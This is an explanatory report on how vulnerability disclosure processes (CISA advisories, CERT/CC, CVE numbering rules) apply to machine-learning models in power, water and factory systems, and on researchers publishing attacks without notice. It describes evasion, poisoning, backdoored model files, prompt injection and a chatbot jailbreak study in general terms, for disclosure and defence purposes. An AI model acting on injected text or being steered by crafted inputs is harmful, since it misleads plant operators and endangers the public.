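# Disclosing vulnerabilities in machine learning used by critical infrastructure

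## Vulnerability reporting and machine learning in industrial systems

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw to those who can fix it, then telling the public. In the established process for the industrial software that runs power grids, water works and factories, someone reports a flaw privately, the vendor prepares a remedy, and the vendor or a government agency publishes a numbered notice. Machine-learning models now do part of the work in the same plants, and academics have found many ways to mislead such models. They have mostly published these findings in papers, outside the established process. How well that process could handle them depends on what the models do and what each step requires.

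### Models inside the plant

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, controllers and sensors that runs a physical process, for example by opening a valve when a tank fills or tripping a breaker when a line carries too much current. ICSs are a type of operational technology (OT), which the US standards institute NIST defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. OT also includes building automation and transport systems. NCCIC, a cyber operations centre formerly run by the US Department of Homeland Security, listed sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, dams, chemicals and water, and NIST finds OT in all of them. The operator is the utility or company that runs the plant. The supplier is the organisation that makes or maintains a product and can change it.

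A machine-learning model is a file of numbers fitted to past data, which other software loads to turn new inputs into predictions. The file and the software can come from different sources. Electricity companies use models to forecast demand hours or days ahead so they can schedule generation. For the rest of the plant, a set of joint principles on AI in operational technology (OT) describes the uses of AI level by level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work on the principles, and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined them.

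At the lowest level, sensors supply the data on which engineers train models. One level up, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models on the device, for instance to spot local anomalies or balance loads. Above them, models read the data that supervisory systems collect and alert staff to early signs of equipment trouble. At the level of the whole site, models use the plant's archived measurements to predict when a machine will need maintenance. Large language models mostly run higher still, in the business network, on data exported from the plant. The agencies also see suppliers building models into their devices, such as models that predict how grid frequency will move. The agencies mix established uses with potential ones and give no counts, so their account is a guide to where models fit but is of little use for judging how many plants have them.

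Many of the risks that CISA and ASD's ACSC describe can arise without an attacker. A model becomes less accurate as the process changes and its training data becomes outdated. False alarms tire staff and cause needless shutdowns, and people who rely on a model lose the skill of running equipment by hand. In the agencies' fictional example, an operator wants thirty days' warning of generator failure, and the risk they list is that the company replaces equipment too early. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

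The agencies also name two kinds of deliberate attack that operators should add to their threat models. Evasion, which the agencies call adversarial inputs, means altering a model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Poisoning means tampering with the training data or the model so that the model later misbehaves.

Most of the advice on defence concerns the systems around the model. Operators should keep a person in the loop for active control, fall back to conventional automation when the model's outputs drop below a threshold, and send data out of the plant network without giving the AI system persistent access to it. If an operator follows this advice, an engineer or an ordinary safety system can catch a wrong prediction before it affects a valve. The harm a misled model can do therefore varies greatly between plants.

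One item in the principles goes beyond ordinary security practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to demand that AI suppliers, in addition to their usual vulnerability disclosure, tell customers of any indication that the AI "can provide improper advice or take inappropriate action", even when no attacker is involved. The advice does not include a procedure for reporting, numbering or publishing what suppliers find, like the one that exists for conventional vulnerabilities.

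### From finder to advisory

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the procedure of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing on an agreed date. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has promoted the term over the older "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that suppliers call it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders call it irresponsible to patch slowly, so the word "responsible" does not resolve their disagreement.

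Suppose a security researcher finds that a controller in pumping stations obeys commands from anyone on its network. In the ideal case described in CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the researcher reports this to the supplier, which checks the claim, acknowledges it, and says when a patch will be ready. The researcher may test the patch, and both publish on the same day. This process depends on the supplier responding to reports. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, asks suppliers to publish a policy on how to report vulnerabilities, to reply within a set time such as two to three business days, and to keep reports out of the customer-support queue, where staff may overlook them or accidentally disclose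 them.

A finder who cannot reach the supplier, or prefers an intermediary, can take the case to CISA. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Bean, 2026) describes the process that follows. Bean leads the team at Idaho National Laboratory that handles disclosures in support of CISA.

CISA learns of vulnerabilities through reports from finders or suppliers, discoveries by its own analysts, and open sources, so a case can begin after someone has already published the flaw. Analysts first search existing records and old cases to check that the flaw is new. An analyst then opens a case, puts the finder and the supplier in touch, preferably through an online platform called VINCE, and asks the supplier to confirm or refute the claim. A test laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary, and it stands in for a supplier or finder who stops cooperating.

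A flaw can get its CVE ID at any point in the process. The ID is a public identifier for one vulnerability under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, and it lets the finder, supplier and operator be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the IDs, each within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers that number flaws in their own products; others are national response teams, researchers or bug-bounty companies.

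The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA whose scope fits best, often the supplier, the first opportunity to assign a CVE identifier. A CNA that is not the supplier should make a good-faith effort to notify the supplier before assigning one. For a flaw that is already public, the CNA with the first opportunity loses it if it declines or does not respond within 72 hours. A supervising body called a Root must then decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another CNA assign the identifier.

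CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists. The CVE Program imposes no disclosure policy of its own and leaves each CNA to publish one, so a CVE ID does not show that anyone coordinated the disclosure. A finder who publishes without notifying anyone can still receive an ID for the finding, as long as it is a vulnerability in a product, as the programme defines those terms.

Meanwhile the supplier works on a patch. Finders commonly set a deadline for publication, and Bean describes the Idaho team as mediating between the finder's publication policy and the supplier's development cycle. If no patch is possible, the parties agree on mitigations, which reduce the danger while the flaw remains. They use the supplier's recommendations first, or those of the finder or the laboratory if the supplier offers none. The finder gets a chance to check that the remedy works, and the publication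 date leaves operators some time to install it.

Last comes the advisory, a public notice that describes the vulnerability, the affected products and what to do. Finder and supplier both review the draft, CISA publishes it on its website, and a record goes to the CVE programme. CISA lists what a good notice contains:

- an accurate description, with the affected products and versions
- the root cause, ideally as an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of general types of error
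- information for judging the risk, such as a severity score, and whether anyone has exploited the flaw
- remedies and mitigations
- the CVE ID, and credit to the finder if the finder agrees

A CISA advisory does not imply that attacks are under way. In Security Magazine's *5 ICS advisories released by CISA, security leaders discuss* (2025), Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo says the purpose is to make operators aware of vulnerabilities quickly, whether or not attackers are using them. CISA keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that it knows attackers have used. It continues to issue advisories at a steady pace. JVN's *CISA ICS Advisory / ICS Medical Advisory* (2026), a Japanese relay of the American notices, lists five new ones for 12 November 2026, all on Siemens products. The first is numbered ICSA-26-316-01, which gives the year, the day of the year and its place in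 that day's batch.

Bean describes how the people who run the process intend it to work, but it can be much slower. One organisation told the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that more than a year often passes between a report to CISA and publication.

### After the advisory

Publishing a vulnerability protects a pumping station only if the operator acts, and operators patch slowly for reasons that have little to do with negligence. Water has to keep flowing, so patching waits for a planned outage. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025), a paper on workarounds for operational technology (OT), summarises measurement studies that trace slow and uneven patching to long maintenance windows, the need for the supplier's approval, and the wide variety of equipment and firmware. OT Security Notes' *Patch Management* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists the steps in order: test the patch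 in a laboratory, check compatibility with the supplier, back everything up, and install only during a scheduled stop.

Until they can install a patch, operators rely on compensating controls, such as separating the vulnerable device from the rest of the network or filtering hostile traffic before it arrives. Sometimes these controls are permanent. CISA's *The Patch Factory*, a diagram of the path from discovery to remedy, includes the remark that "not everything can or will be patched". The mitigation section of an industrial advisory is therefore very important, and an advisory without a patch is still worth publishing. The same constraints limit any remedy for a model, because an operator that treats a retrained model like any other change to the plant would put it through the same tests and wait for an outage to install it.

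The disclosure process is also useful to operators before anything goes wrong. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, a note from the water sector's information-sharing centre, suggests that utilities use the 2026 guide to evaluate their suppliers. A published policy and timely CVE records count in a supplier's favour.

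### The coordinating bodies

CISA inherited its industrial work from the Department of Homeland Security's Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team (ICS-CERT). The team was operating by early 2009 and opened a coordination centre in Idaho Falls that November, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *ICS-CERT* (2009). During 2017, NCCIC merged the team's functions with those of US-CERT, which dealt with ordinary information technology. CISA took over the combined work after Congress created the agency in November 2018.

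The industrial pages moved into a merged website in June 2019 (WaterISAC, *DHS CISA Announces Relaunch of Integrated Website*, 2019). On 24 February 2023, CISA retired the US-CERT and ICS-CERT names and moved the content to its own site (MeriTalk, *CISA Launches Brand New Website, Retires US-CERT*). Earlier papers and notices refer to ICS-CERT for work that CISA now does.

The procedure itself barely changed. Chemical Facility Security News (2016) described a five-step ICS-CERT process that began with collection, analysis and the coordination of mitigations. *CISA's Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, a summary from the defence and security association AFCEA, lists five steps that begin the same way and end with applying the mitigation and disclosing the flaw. The procedure has lasted through several reorganisations, so it probably suits the flaws it handles, but it developed around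 products with a known manufacturer.

CERT/CC does similar brokering for software vulnerabilities more broadly. It publishes Vulnerability Notes (numbered with the prefix VU#), often at the same time as the finder or supplier publishes, and its default disclosure deadline is 45 days. Under its disclosure policy, it passes reports about US government websites to CISA. A finder with an industrial flaw could approach either body, but CISA publishes the long series of industrial advisories.

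Germany's counterpart for industrial products, CERT@VDE, is part of the electrical engineering association VDE, not a ministry. It has been a CNA since 2020 and in July 2025 became the country's first Root, which appoints, trains and supervises other CNAs, as VDE (2025) announced. Its powers come from the manufacturers that choose to work with it, which have authorised it to process incoming reports, publish advisories on their products and assign CVE IDs, as CERT@VDE explains.

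Under its *Disclosure Policy*, CERT@VDE will publish a vulnerability, with the finder's agreement and whether or not a patch exists, if the manufacturer ignores calls and emails and offers no acceptable schedule. A finder who wishes to stay anonymous can leave all contact with the manufacturer to CERT@VDE. VDE names other Roots outside the United States, including JPCERT/CC in Japan, INCIBE-CERT in Spain, and the Thales Group, a company, in France.

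### Three cases

A flaw in a machine learning model can enter the vulnerability reporting system in quite different situations, and most of the difficulty comes from these differences. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that an operator can buy an AI system, build one, or work with a supplier to adapt one. The first two cases are bought systems and built systems, and another comes from academic research.

A vendor model is a model sold inside a product, such as an anomaly detector that comes with a supplier's monitoring package and runs at dozens of utilities. This case has nearly everything the CVD procedure requires. The supplier can receive and test a report, the product has a name and version numbers, and there are customers to notify. It is still unclear whether the supplier, or any CNA, would accept a wrong prediction as a vulnerability, and what a patch for it would consist of.

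An in-house model is one that an operator trains for itself, such as a demand forecaster that a regional electricity company has fitted to its own meter readings. The operator is also the supplier, so a finder would still know whom to contact. CERT/CC notes that CVD also covers flaws in a single running system, such as a misconfigured router, which the organisation running the system can repair directly, although public disclosure is less common in such cases. A flaw in an in-house model is unlikely to receive a CVE ID, because the CVE Program tells CNAs that they should not assign IDs to vulnerabilities in products that have never been publicly available. An adapted model, which an operator buys and retrains on its own data, falls between the vendor model and the in-house model, and responsibility for it may be hard to determine.

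A benchmark finding is an attack shown only on a public test dataset. For example, a university group might download recordings from an experimental water plant, train a detector on them, and show that altered inputs get past it. Because the group built the model itself and no utility runs it, there is no supplier to validate the claim and no affected version to list. The same attack may work on models that companies sell or run, but the group usually cannot find out which ones.

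## How academic attacks on infrastructure models are published

University groups that find a way to mislead a model usually publish a paper about it without first telling the companies that make or run such models. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) called this the "zero notification paradigm" in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. All of them worked at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and two belonged to CERT/CC, which helps researchers notify vendors about vulnerabilities before making them public.

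### The zero-notification custom

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on models and defences against them, tend to publish with "no prior warning to those who develop or use the algorithm", according to Spring and colleagues. Some people in ordinary software security also publish without warning, and argue for doing so, but most give the supplier time to prepare a fix first.

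The field was already large by 2020. Spring and colleagues cite a tracker that listed over 1,900 papers since 2014 and a review that traces the earliest attack to 2004.

Spring and colleagues illustrate the gap between machine learning researchers and people who disclose vulnerabilities with a CERT/CC notice, VU#425163. It describes how an attacker can cause errors in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of fitting a model through many small corrections. They expected that giving this flaw a CVE ID would confuse the researchers who found it, because those researchers had known about it for years. Warning suppliers would also have been difficult, since no list exists of which products use which algorithms.

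Spring and colleagues thought researchers and suppliers would almost certainly clash over advance notice, but they declined to guess how the conflict would end. For example, a researcher might post a flaw in an algorithm online, and by the next morning a widely used product could have a CVE ID because of it. The supplier would expect to have had notice, but the researcher would see nothing unusual in giving none.

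This is a description of a field by people who dealt with it, and they did not count papers. Two later surveys did.

### Counts of disclosure statements

For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues looked for disclosure statements in 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacking or defending language models. They collected the papers by keyword from the main archive of language processing research, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. In each paper they checked the places where a statement would normally appear, including footnotes, and then searched the full text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company".

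None of the 80 papers in the survey declared a coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics at all. Some researchers may have sent a private email without mentioning it, so the survey doesn't quite show that nobody gave notice. The sample is a reasonable size, and Lent and colleagues estimate that it covers at least 35% of the relevant work at the field's main conferences.

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Of these, 257 papers, about 22%, mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, and 839 had no discussion of ethics. Most of those 839 papers offered proofs, system designs or detection methods and had no specific vulnerability to report, so the 22% is not a compliance rate. Still, 257 papers in this survey mentioned disclosure and none did in the other,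 which suggests that the two fields have different habits.

Neither survey reports results for infrastructure separately. There seems to be no count of disclosure statements in papers that attack grid, water or factory models, so nobody knows what share of them were published after a warning to a supplier or operator. Individual papers can show what researchers test on, which largely determines whether there is anyone to warn.

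### Grid, water and factory papers

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) attacks a model that forecasts electricity demand and traces the effect on a plan for restoring power after an outage. The researchers simulated the restoration and checked the outcome with a power flow calculation. They describe the attack as a "diagnostic stress-testing tool", which presents it as a service to the model's owner.

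Research on attacking machine learning in power grids goes back to at least 2018. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) concerns schemes in which customers shift their consumption to suit the grid. Its reference list includes the 2018 conference paper *Is machine learning in power systems vulnerable?*, a 2019 paper on attacking demand forecasts, and papers from 2022 to 2024 on wind power forecasts and on models that estimate a grid's condition from its measurements. All of these papers are openly published.

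Research on water systems relies heavily on SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for research and training. Its operators have released recordings of normal operation and staged attacks. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) uses the attack recordings to test an intrusion detection model. The researchers altered the data partly to train a more robust detector. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) studies detectors trained on contaminated data and cites SWaT and two earlier papers on attacking industrial detectors.

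For factories, the nearest equivalent is work on predictive maintenance. *ConfGuard* (2026) proposes a safeguard for AI agents that schedule maintenance. The researchers tested it with an attack that Basak and colleagues had already published and demonstrated on a public NASA dataset about jet engines. Such reuse is normal in science, and it depends on the original researchers publishing enough detail for others to repeat their work.

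None of these experiments, as described, concerns a named commercial product. Two use public data and one is a calculation, so they closely resemble the benchmark finding.

*Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026) studies real equipment rather than attacking a machine-learning model. It measures how many solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, are exposed on the internet, and estimates what that could mean for the grid on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The researchers notified the affected vendors before publication and briefed senior officials at the US Department of Energy. They published their analysis code, but the public version of their companion tool will use a grid model altered so that nobody could use it to plan an attack on the real network. Only vetted researchers will get the unaltered model.

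Research on inverters and research on forecasting models both deal with threats to electricity supply. Someone who trains a forecaster on public data, however, has no device maker to contact and no grid that people depend on, as the inverter researchers did.

### What conferences require

Authors also respond to what conferences ask for. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, none of the four leading security conferences required a discussion of ethics in 2024, though three set expectations for vulnerability disclosure. The rules have since changed, but not all in the same way.

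The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has the firmest rule on disclosure. For its 2027 meeting, every author must fill in an ethics field, even if the entry is "None". Those who have found a vulnerability are "required to disclose vulnerabilities no later than the rebuttal deadline", when authors' responses to reviewers are due. The chairs can allow more time in exceptional cases, and reviewers may treat a failure to disclose as grounds for rejection.

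USENIX, whose security symposium is another of the four, has relaxed its ethics rule. For 2026 it required every submission to include an analysis of the people and organisations the research might affect, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). For 2027 the ethics appendix is "no longer mandatory (but is strongly encouraged)". The organisers expect most submissions to need little ethical analysis and want to save the effort for new or substantial risks. They can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

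The NDSS Symposium makes the ethics section optional for 2027, but authors who report a "potentially high-impact vulnerability" should describe their disclosure, or at least their plan for one. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 requires an ethics section in papers that raise ethical concerns, such as those with "real-world vulnerability analysis", and lists responsible disclosure as an example of how to reduce harm.

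Most of this wording concerns flaws in something that people use. The IEEE symposium's rule covers software, hardware and "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems". A group that trains its own anomaly detector on SWaT recordings and then defeats it has not found a vulnerability in a deployed system, at least on a plain reading. The group would still have to consider the symposium's separate request that papers on new attack methods discuss how others could misuse them. But that discussion goes to reviewers and readers, and the group need not tell any supplier about it before publication.

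ACM CCS also requires machine-learning papers to show that an attack is general, for example that it is "not limited to a specific model", and to describe an attacker who could plausibly exist in practice. Both requirements make sense scientifically, since an attack that works on a single model teaches little, but they may push authors away from studying products. An attack on one vendor's detector probably makes a weaker paper than an attack on several families of detector, and the more general the finding, the harder it is to decide which supplier to tell first.

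Conferences also expect authors to share their code and data, and both USENIX and ACM CCS require an explanation for anything withheld. USENIX makes acceptance conditional on publishing all material that can be public, with exceptions for reasons including "adversarial risk". ACM CCS lets authors hold back attack methods whose early release would endanger running systems.

Machine learning has its own security conference, IEEE SaTML. The first topic on its 2026 list is "novel attacks on machine learning".

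A larger gap is that many papers on infrastructure models are never submitted to a security conference. Most of the grid attacks cited in the demand response paper appeared in engineering publications, such as *IEEE Transactions on Smart Grid* and *IET Renewable Power Generation*. The four security conferences' calls for papers do not cover these papers, so tightening the calls would miss much of the work on power systems.

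### Why researchers see no need for notice

The most common justification for not disclosing an attack is that there is nobody to notify. Lent and colleagues say this partly explains why they found no disclosures, because many of the papers attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, or old, freely available ones. They do not fully accept the justification, because some of the old models came from companies such as Google and Meta, which still distribute them, and papers on newer proprietary models did not mention disclosure either.

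The justification is stronger for infrastructure. Utilities and suppliers rarely publish their models, and testing a real product can bring legal trouble, so researchers use public data and have no product to name.

A second justification is that the class of attack is already public. *ADVERSA* (2026) is unusually open about this. Its author tested commercial chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, got some of them to break their rules, and told none of the companies, because "no novel technical vulnerability was identified". The general approaches were already in the literature. The author still withheld the exact prompts because they could help people with bad intentions, but offered them to researchers on request.

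This argument would be weak for ordinary software. Programmers have known about buffer overflows, a common memory error, for decades, but finders still report each new one because the program's supplier may not know about it. A weakness in a model, however, may be common to all models trained the same way, so a supplier that has followed the literature could already assume its model is affected. It is doubtful that suppliers of industrial products do follow the literature. Spring and colleagues reported that people working on policy and engineering were complaining in 2020 that information about these flaws was not reaching those who needed it.

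The third reason is credit, which is harder to document because researchers don't state it in their papers. Conferences favor new results, so a group that waits three months for a supplier to reply may see another group publish first. Lent and colleagues point to bug bounties and public rankings as rewards for security researchers who wait, and describe coordinated disclosure as prestigious in that field. Language-model researchers earn their reputation from papers, and their field expects them to repeat each experiment on more and more models, which is easier to scale up than writing personally to every supplier.

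Researchers who attack named AI products can notify the vendors, although this can take a lot of work. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes flaws in AI email assistants. The researchers contacted 67 vendors, 22 of which acknowledged the problem, and the work led to 16 CVE IDs. The flaws were still unfixed when the paper came out, so the public version omits the ID numbers to avoid pointing attackers to vulnerable products.

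That is far from zero notification, which suggests that the custom depends on the target as well as the field. A named product makes notification easier, but *ADVERSA* also involved named products and identifiable companies, and its author still told nobody.

### From the test setting to the plant

Another argument for publishing without prior notice is that the result may not apply to any real plant. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) summarises a July 2022 workshop of security, legal and government experts. Most attacks known at the time had occurred in research settings, though there was some evidence of real-world use. The participants expected attacks to become more frequent as more organisations adopted models.

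Part of the difficulty is that an attack may work on one version of a model and fail on another. Musser and colleagues note that some organisations update their models continually with new data, and that others adapt a central model separately for each device. Plant operators also normally fit a model to their own equipment. Basak and colleagues found that their attack carried over from one model to another, but they showed this within NASA's jet engine data, which is very different from a pump station's readings.

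The physical process can also make an attack fail. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes earlier attacks that researchers designed by hand and launched on SWaT. Some did not have the intended effect and others had no effect, although SWaT is much smaller than a plant that serves a city. Attacking a physical plant is a harder test than altering recorded data, because recorded data does not respond to the attacker. An experiment on recordings can show whether a detector would raise an alarm, but it gives little evidence of what the water would do.

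Many experiments also end at the model's prediction and don't test whether an engineer would catch the error. *ConfGuard* reports no known earlier work that followed an attack on a maintenance forecast through an AI agent to the choice of repair.

Researchers often assume an attacker who can change a model's inputs only slightly, because that case is easier to analyse mathematically. Spring and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because permissions on real computers are usually all or nothing, and an attacker who can alter a file at all has little reason to alter it only slightly. Although this assumption makes the attacker weaker than a real intruder in one respect, a paper that assumes the attacker already has access to the data makes them stronger in another, because it leaves out the work of breaking into the plant network.

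A laboratory result can understate the danger. The organisers of RAISE 2026, a workshop on the security of AI in real deployments, warn that running systems can have vulnerabilities that "isolated or benchmark-based evaluations miss", because some risks appear only when models, rules, data flows and people interact. Usually only the operator or supplier can test a published attack against the model a particular plant runs.

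## What counts as a vulnerability

If a supplier tries a published attack on its own anomaly detector and the attack works, somebody has to decide that this is a vulnerability before a CVE ID or an advisory can follow. That decision is easy for most ordinary software, but even professional vulnerability analysts have disagreed about models.

### Vulnerability and weakness

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules for CNAs, in force since 25 August 2026, defines a vulnerability in two parts. The first is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, to read, alter or block what they shouldn't). The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon joins the parts, so it is unclear whether a case must meet both.

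CERT/CC's definition matches the second half. Spring and colleagues use this definition and add that the cause may be a software defect, a configuration or design decision, an unexpected interaction between systems, or a change in the environment. A product can therefore be vulnerable without containing a bug. A security policy is what the owner wants the system to permit and forbid, and much of it is unwritten. Even if a utility never writes down that strangers must not open its valves, a controller that lets them violates its policy.

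A weakness is a general type of error, such as those in the CWE catalogue, and a vulnerability is an occurrence of that error in a product. If two web browsers from different companies each contain a buffer overflow, the weakness is the same but each vulnerability gets its own CVE ID.

Under rule 4.1.2, CNAs should not count a condition with no security impact as a vulnerability, so a demand forecaster that is merely out of date would normally not qualify. Proposals for AI reporting use the wider term "flaw", which includes such cases.

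The CWE catalogue, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, has had an entry for misled models since March 2018. *CWE-1039* covers products that use machine learning or something similar to recognise complex inputs, but do not properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to produce a wrong answer. The entry is broad, and MITRE advises careful review before applying it to a real vulnerability. MITRE also admits that this part of the catalogue lacks detail, perhaps because security researchers have done little work on classification. The entry's examples are speech and image recognition, automated cyber defence and chatbots. An anomaly detector fits the entry's description reasonably well, but a demand forecaster fits badly because it estimates a quantity and does not recognise anything.

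A flaw in a particular product can get its own CVE ID even if a weakness entry already covers that type of flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a flaw, filed under CWE-1039, that lets attackers fool Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, which lists such records, also includes a 2023 bypass of the policies configured in Cisco's Snort, a program that inspects network traffic. The Windows Hello case shows that a way to fool a recogniser can count as a vulnerability, at least when the recogniser controls access.

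### The case for inclusion

In the CVE Program's rules, "must" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" leaves the choice to the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Many of the rules that apply to models use "should" or "may", so two careful CNAs could reach different answers without either breaking the rules.

The argument for treating a misled model as a vulnerability starts from the premise that crafted input violates a security policy, but nobody writes such a policy for a prediction. Spring and colleagues suggest that the error rate the owner accepts could serve as one. If a company installs a detector expecting it to miss few anomalies, an attacker can push the misses above the accepted rate by repeatedly supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. For a model that outputs a number, such as a forecaster, the policy would be a tolerance, for instance that the forecast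 stays within a few per cent of actual demand. Spring and colleagues concede that security analysts find policies based on probabilities hard to reason about.

This premise is weaker when the attacker already has access. The CVE Program gives an increase in the attacker's access as one example of a security impact. Someone who can rewrite sensor readings inside a plant has already broken in, and gains nothing new when a detector misses the change. Someone who can influence only the data a model takes from outside the company does gain something, because the model lets them affect a decision inside the company.

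Under rule 4.2.3, CNAs must not treat the type of technology, such as artificial intelligence or machine learning, "as the sole basis for determining assignment". A CNA therefore can't refuse a report just because it concerns machine learning, or assign an ID just because the product contains a model. The rule applies only after a CNA has decided that a vulnerability exists, so a CNA that decides none exists can turn the report away without breaking the rule.

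The last premise is rule 4.4.3, which advises a CNA that still can't decide after a reasonable effort in good faith to "err on the side of assignment", so that people have an identifier with which to discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. Rule 4.4.4 requires the CVE Program to consider changing its rules if a consensus about such issues develops. These provisions would seem to cover an unusual report about a model, unless the CNA thinks another rule already settles the matter, and there is such a rule for detectors.

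### Bypassing an imperfect detector

Rule 4.1.6 advises CNAs not to count "the ability to bypass inherently imperfect detection" or imperfect techniques meant to block exploits as a vulnerability. The CVE Program does not explain why, but one possible reason is the number of IDs this would create. Every antivirus scanner misses some malicious programs, and if each miss were a vulnerability, every new virus could produce an ID for every scanner that failed to catch it.

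In the case of the vendor model, suppose an intruder falsifies a water company's tank readings so that the anomaly detector in its monitoring package raises no alarm. The detector is meant to detect anomalies, and its supplier would readily admit that it sometimes misses them. On a plain reading, the CNA should not assign a CVE ID.

One of the CVE Program's two examples of exceptions is a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective". A finder could argue that this describes an intrusion detector that a competent intruder can always get past. The supplier could reply that the detector catches failing sensors and clumsy tampering, and that this is most of what a plant needs. The rules set no threshold, such as a share of attacks missed, and a result on a public dataset would probably not settle the argument.

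The other exception is a specific vulnerability in how the supplier implemented the technique. If a coding error makes the package ignore one of the tank sensors, the CNA should treat it as an ordinary bug for the supplier to fix. This exception is easier to use, but it doesn't cover the academic findings, which mostly concern how the trained model responds to its inputs.

The previous version was more favorable to finders in one respect. In May 2025 the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* gave a different example of an exception, a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". If a supplier advertised that its package caught falsified tank levels and it did not, the finder had a good case. The 2026 revision history calls the new wording a clarification, but it drops this example. The finder's argument is now weaker but still possible, because the new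 exceptions are only examples and the 2026 rules still list the violation of a "security policy or claim" among the matters for a CNA's judgment.

The supplier can also settle the question itself. If it decides that its product has a vulnerability, under rule 4.1.1 other CNAs should agree. A supplier could therefore assign a CVE ID to a missed falsification, and few would object. Cisco's Snort record dates from November 2023, before the assignment rules mentioned detection bypass, but a supplier could still make the same choice today.

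Rule 4.1.6 mainly affects models used for security. It doesn't cover a demand forecaster, which does not detect attacks, and it probably doesn't cover a model that predicts when a pump will wear out. Reports about these models still have to show a security impact and a violated policy, which is harder when the model wasn't designed for security.

Poisoning may qualify under a separate rule, 4.1.8, which lets CNAs treat a product modified to become malicious as having a vulnerability. The rule's examples include backdoors and similar supply chain compromises. If someone tampered with a model file before the supplier shipped it, the customer's report would fit this rule fairly well, even if the CNA did not count evasion as a vulnerability.

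The CVE Program has been trying to give CNAs clearer advice. According to Keller, in *No CVE, no problem*, a blog post from the security company Zafran, a working group on AI formed in August 2024 and reached an early view on prompt injection. In this attack, crafted text makes a language model act against its instructions. The group thought that cases that amount to detection bypass should generally not get CVE IDs, while cases that expose personal data or hidden functions could. Applied to a plant, that distinction would exclude a detector that fails to raise an alarm and might include a model that reveals confidential data.

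In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme, discussed the group's draft playbook. The group had concluded that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. The discussion also covered the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. The revision history of the 2026 rules lists no change specific to AI.

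### When accepted practice becomes a vulnerability

A model that was acceptable when the supplier trained it might become unacceptable later. Under rule 4.1.13, CNAs may treat "sociotechnical and other changes over time" as creating new vulnerabilities or new types of vulnerability. The CVE Program gives the example of some older cryptographic algorithms, including MD5, that became insecure as computers got faster. It also cites protocols that send data unencrypted, which engineers once considered normal.

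Spring and colleagues make a similar point with a comparison from Householder, one of the group. Buildings were not vulnerable to aeroplanes until aeroplanes were invented, even though the buildings had not changed.

Training an anomaly detector only on ordinary plant data, without testing it against a deliberate opponent, looks like a candidate for this rule. Engineers may come to regard it as they now regard an unencrypted password. However, a CNA could reasonably say that a supplier should have moved on from MD5 and unencrypted protocols because they had replacements, while models have no comparably secure replacement. Perhaps only the lack of testing will come to be seen as unacceptable, since any supplier can test against known attacks. The rule is optional and leaves the timing to the CNA's judgment.

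### What VU#425163 asserts

The hardest case concerns a whole method of training models. On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published Vulnerability Note VU#425163, about classifiers trained by gradient descent. CERT/CC asserts that anyone who can influence such a classifier's input can, with enough effort, make it give a wrong answer of their choosing. In the examples it knew of, this took from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers.

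Formally, a developer trains a model by looking for the settings that minimize its average error over the data. For a neural network the true minimum is usually out of reach, so developers use gradient descent to find settings that are good enough. CERT/CC claims that, given an input x that the trained network labels y, someone can find another input x′, less than some distance ε from x, that the network gives a different label y′, and that y′ can be any label. CERT/CC calls ε "arbitrary", which is too strong if it means as small as one likes, because a tiny enough change will normally leave the label as it was. The practical concern is that small changes often suffice.

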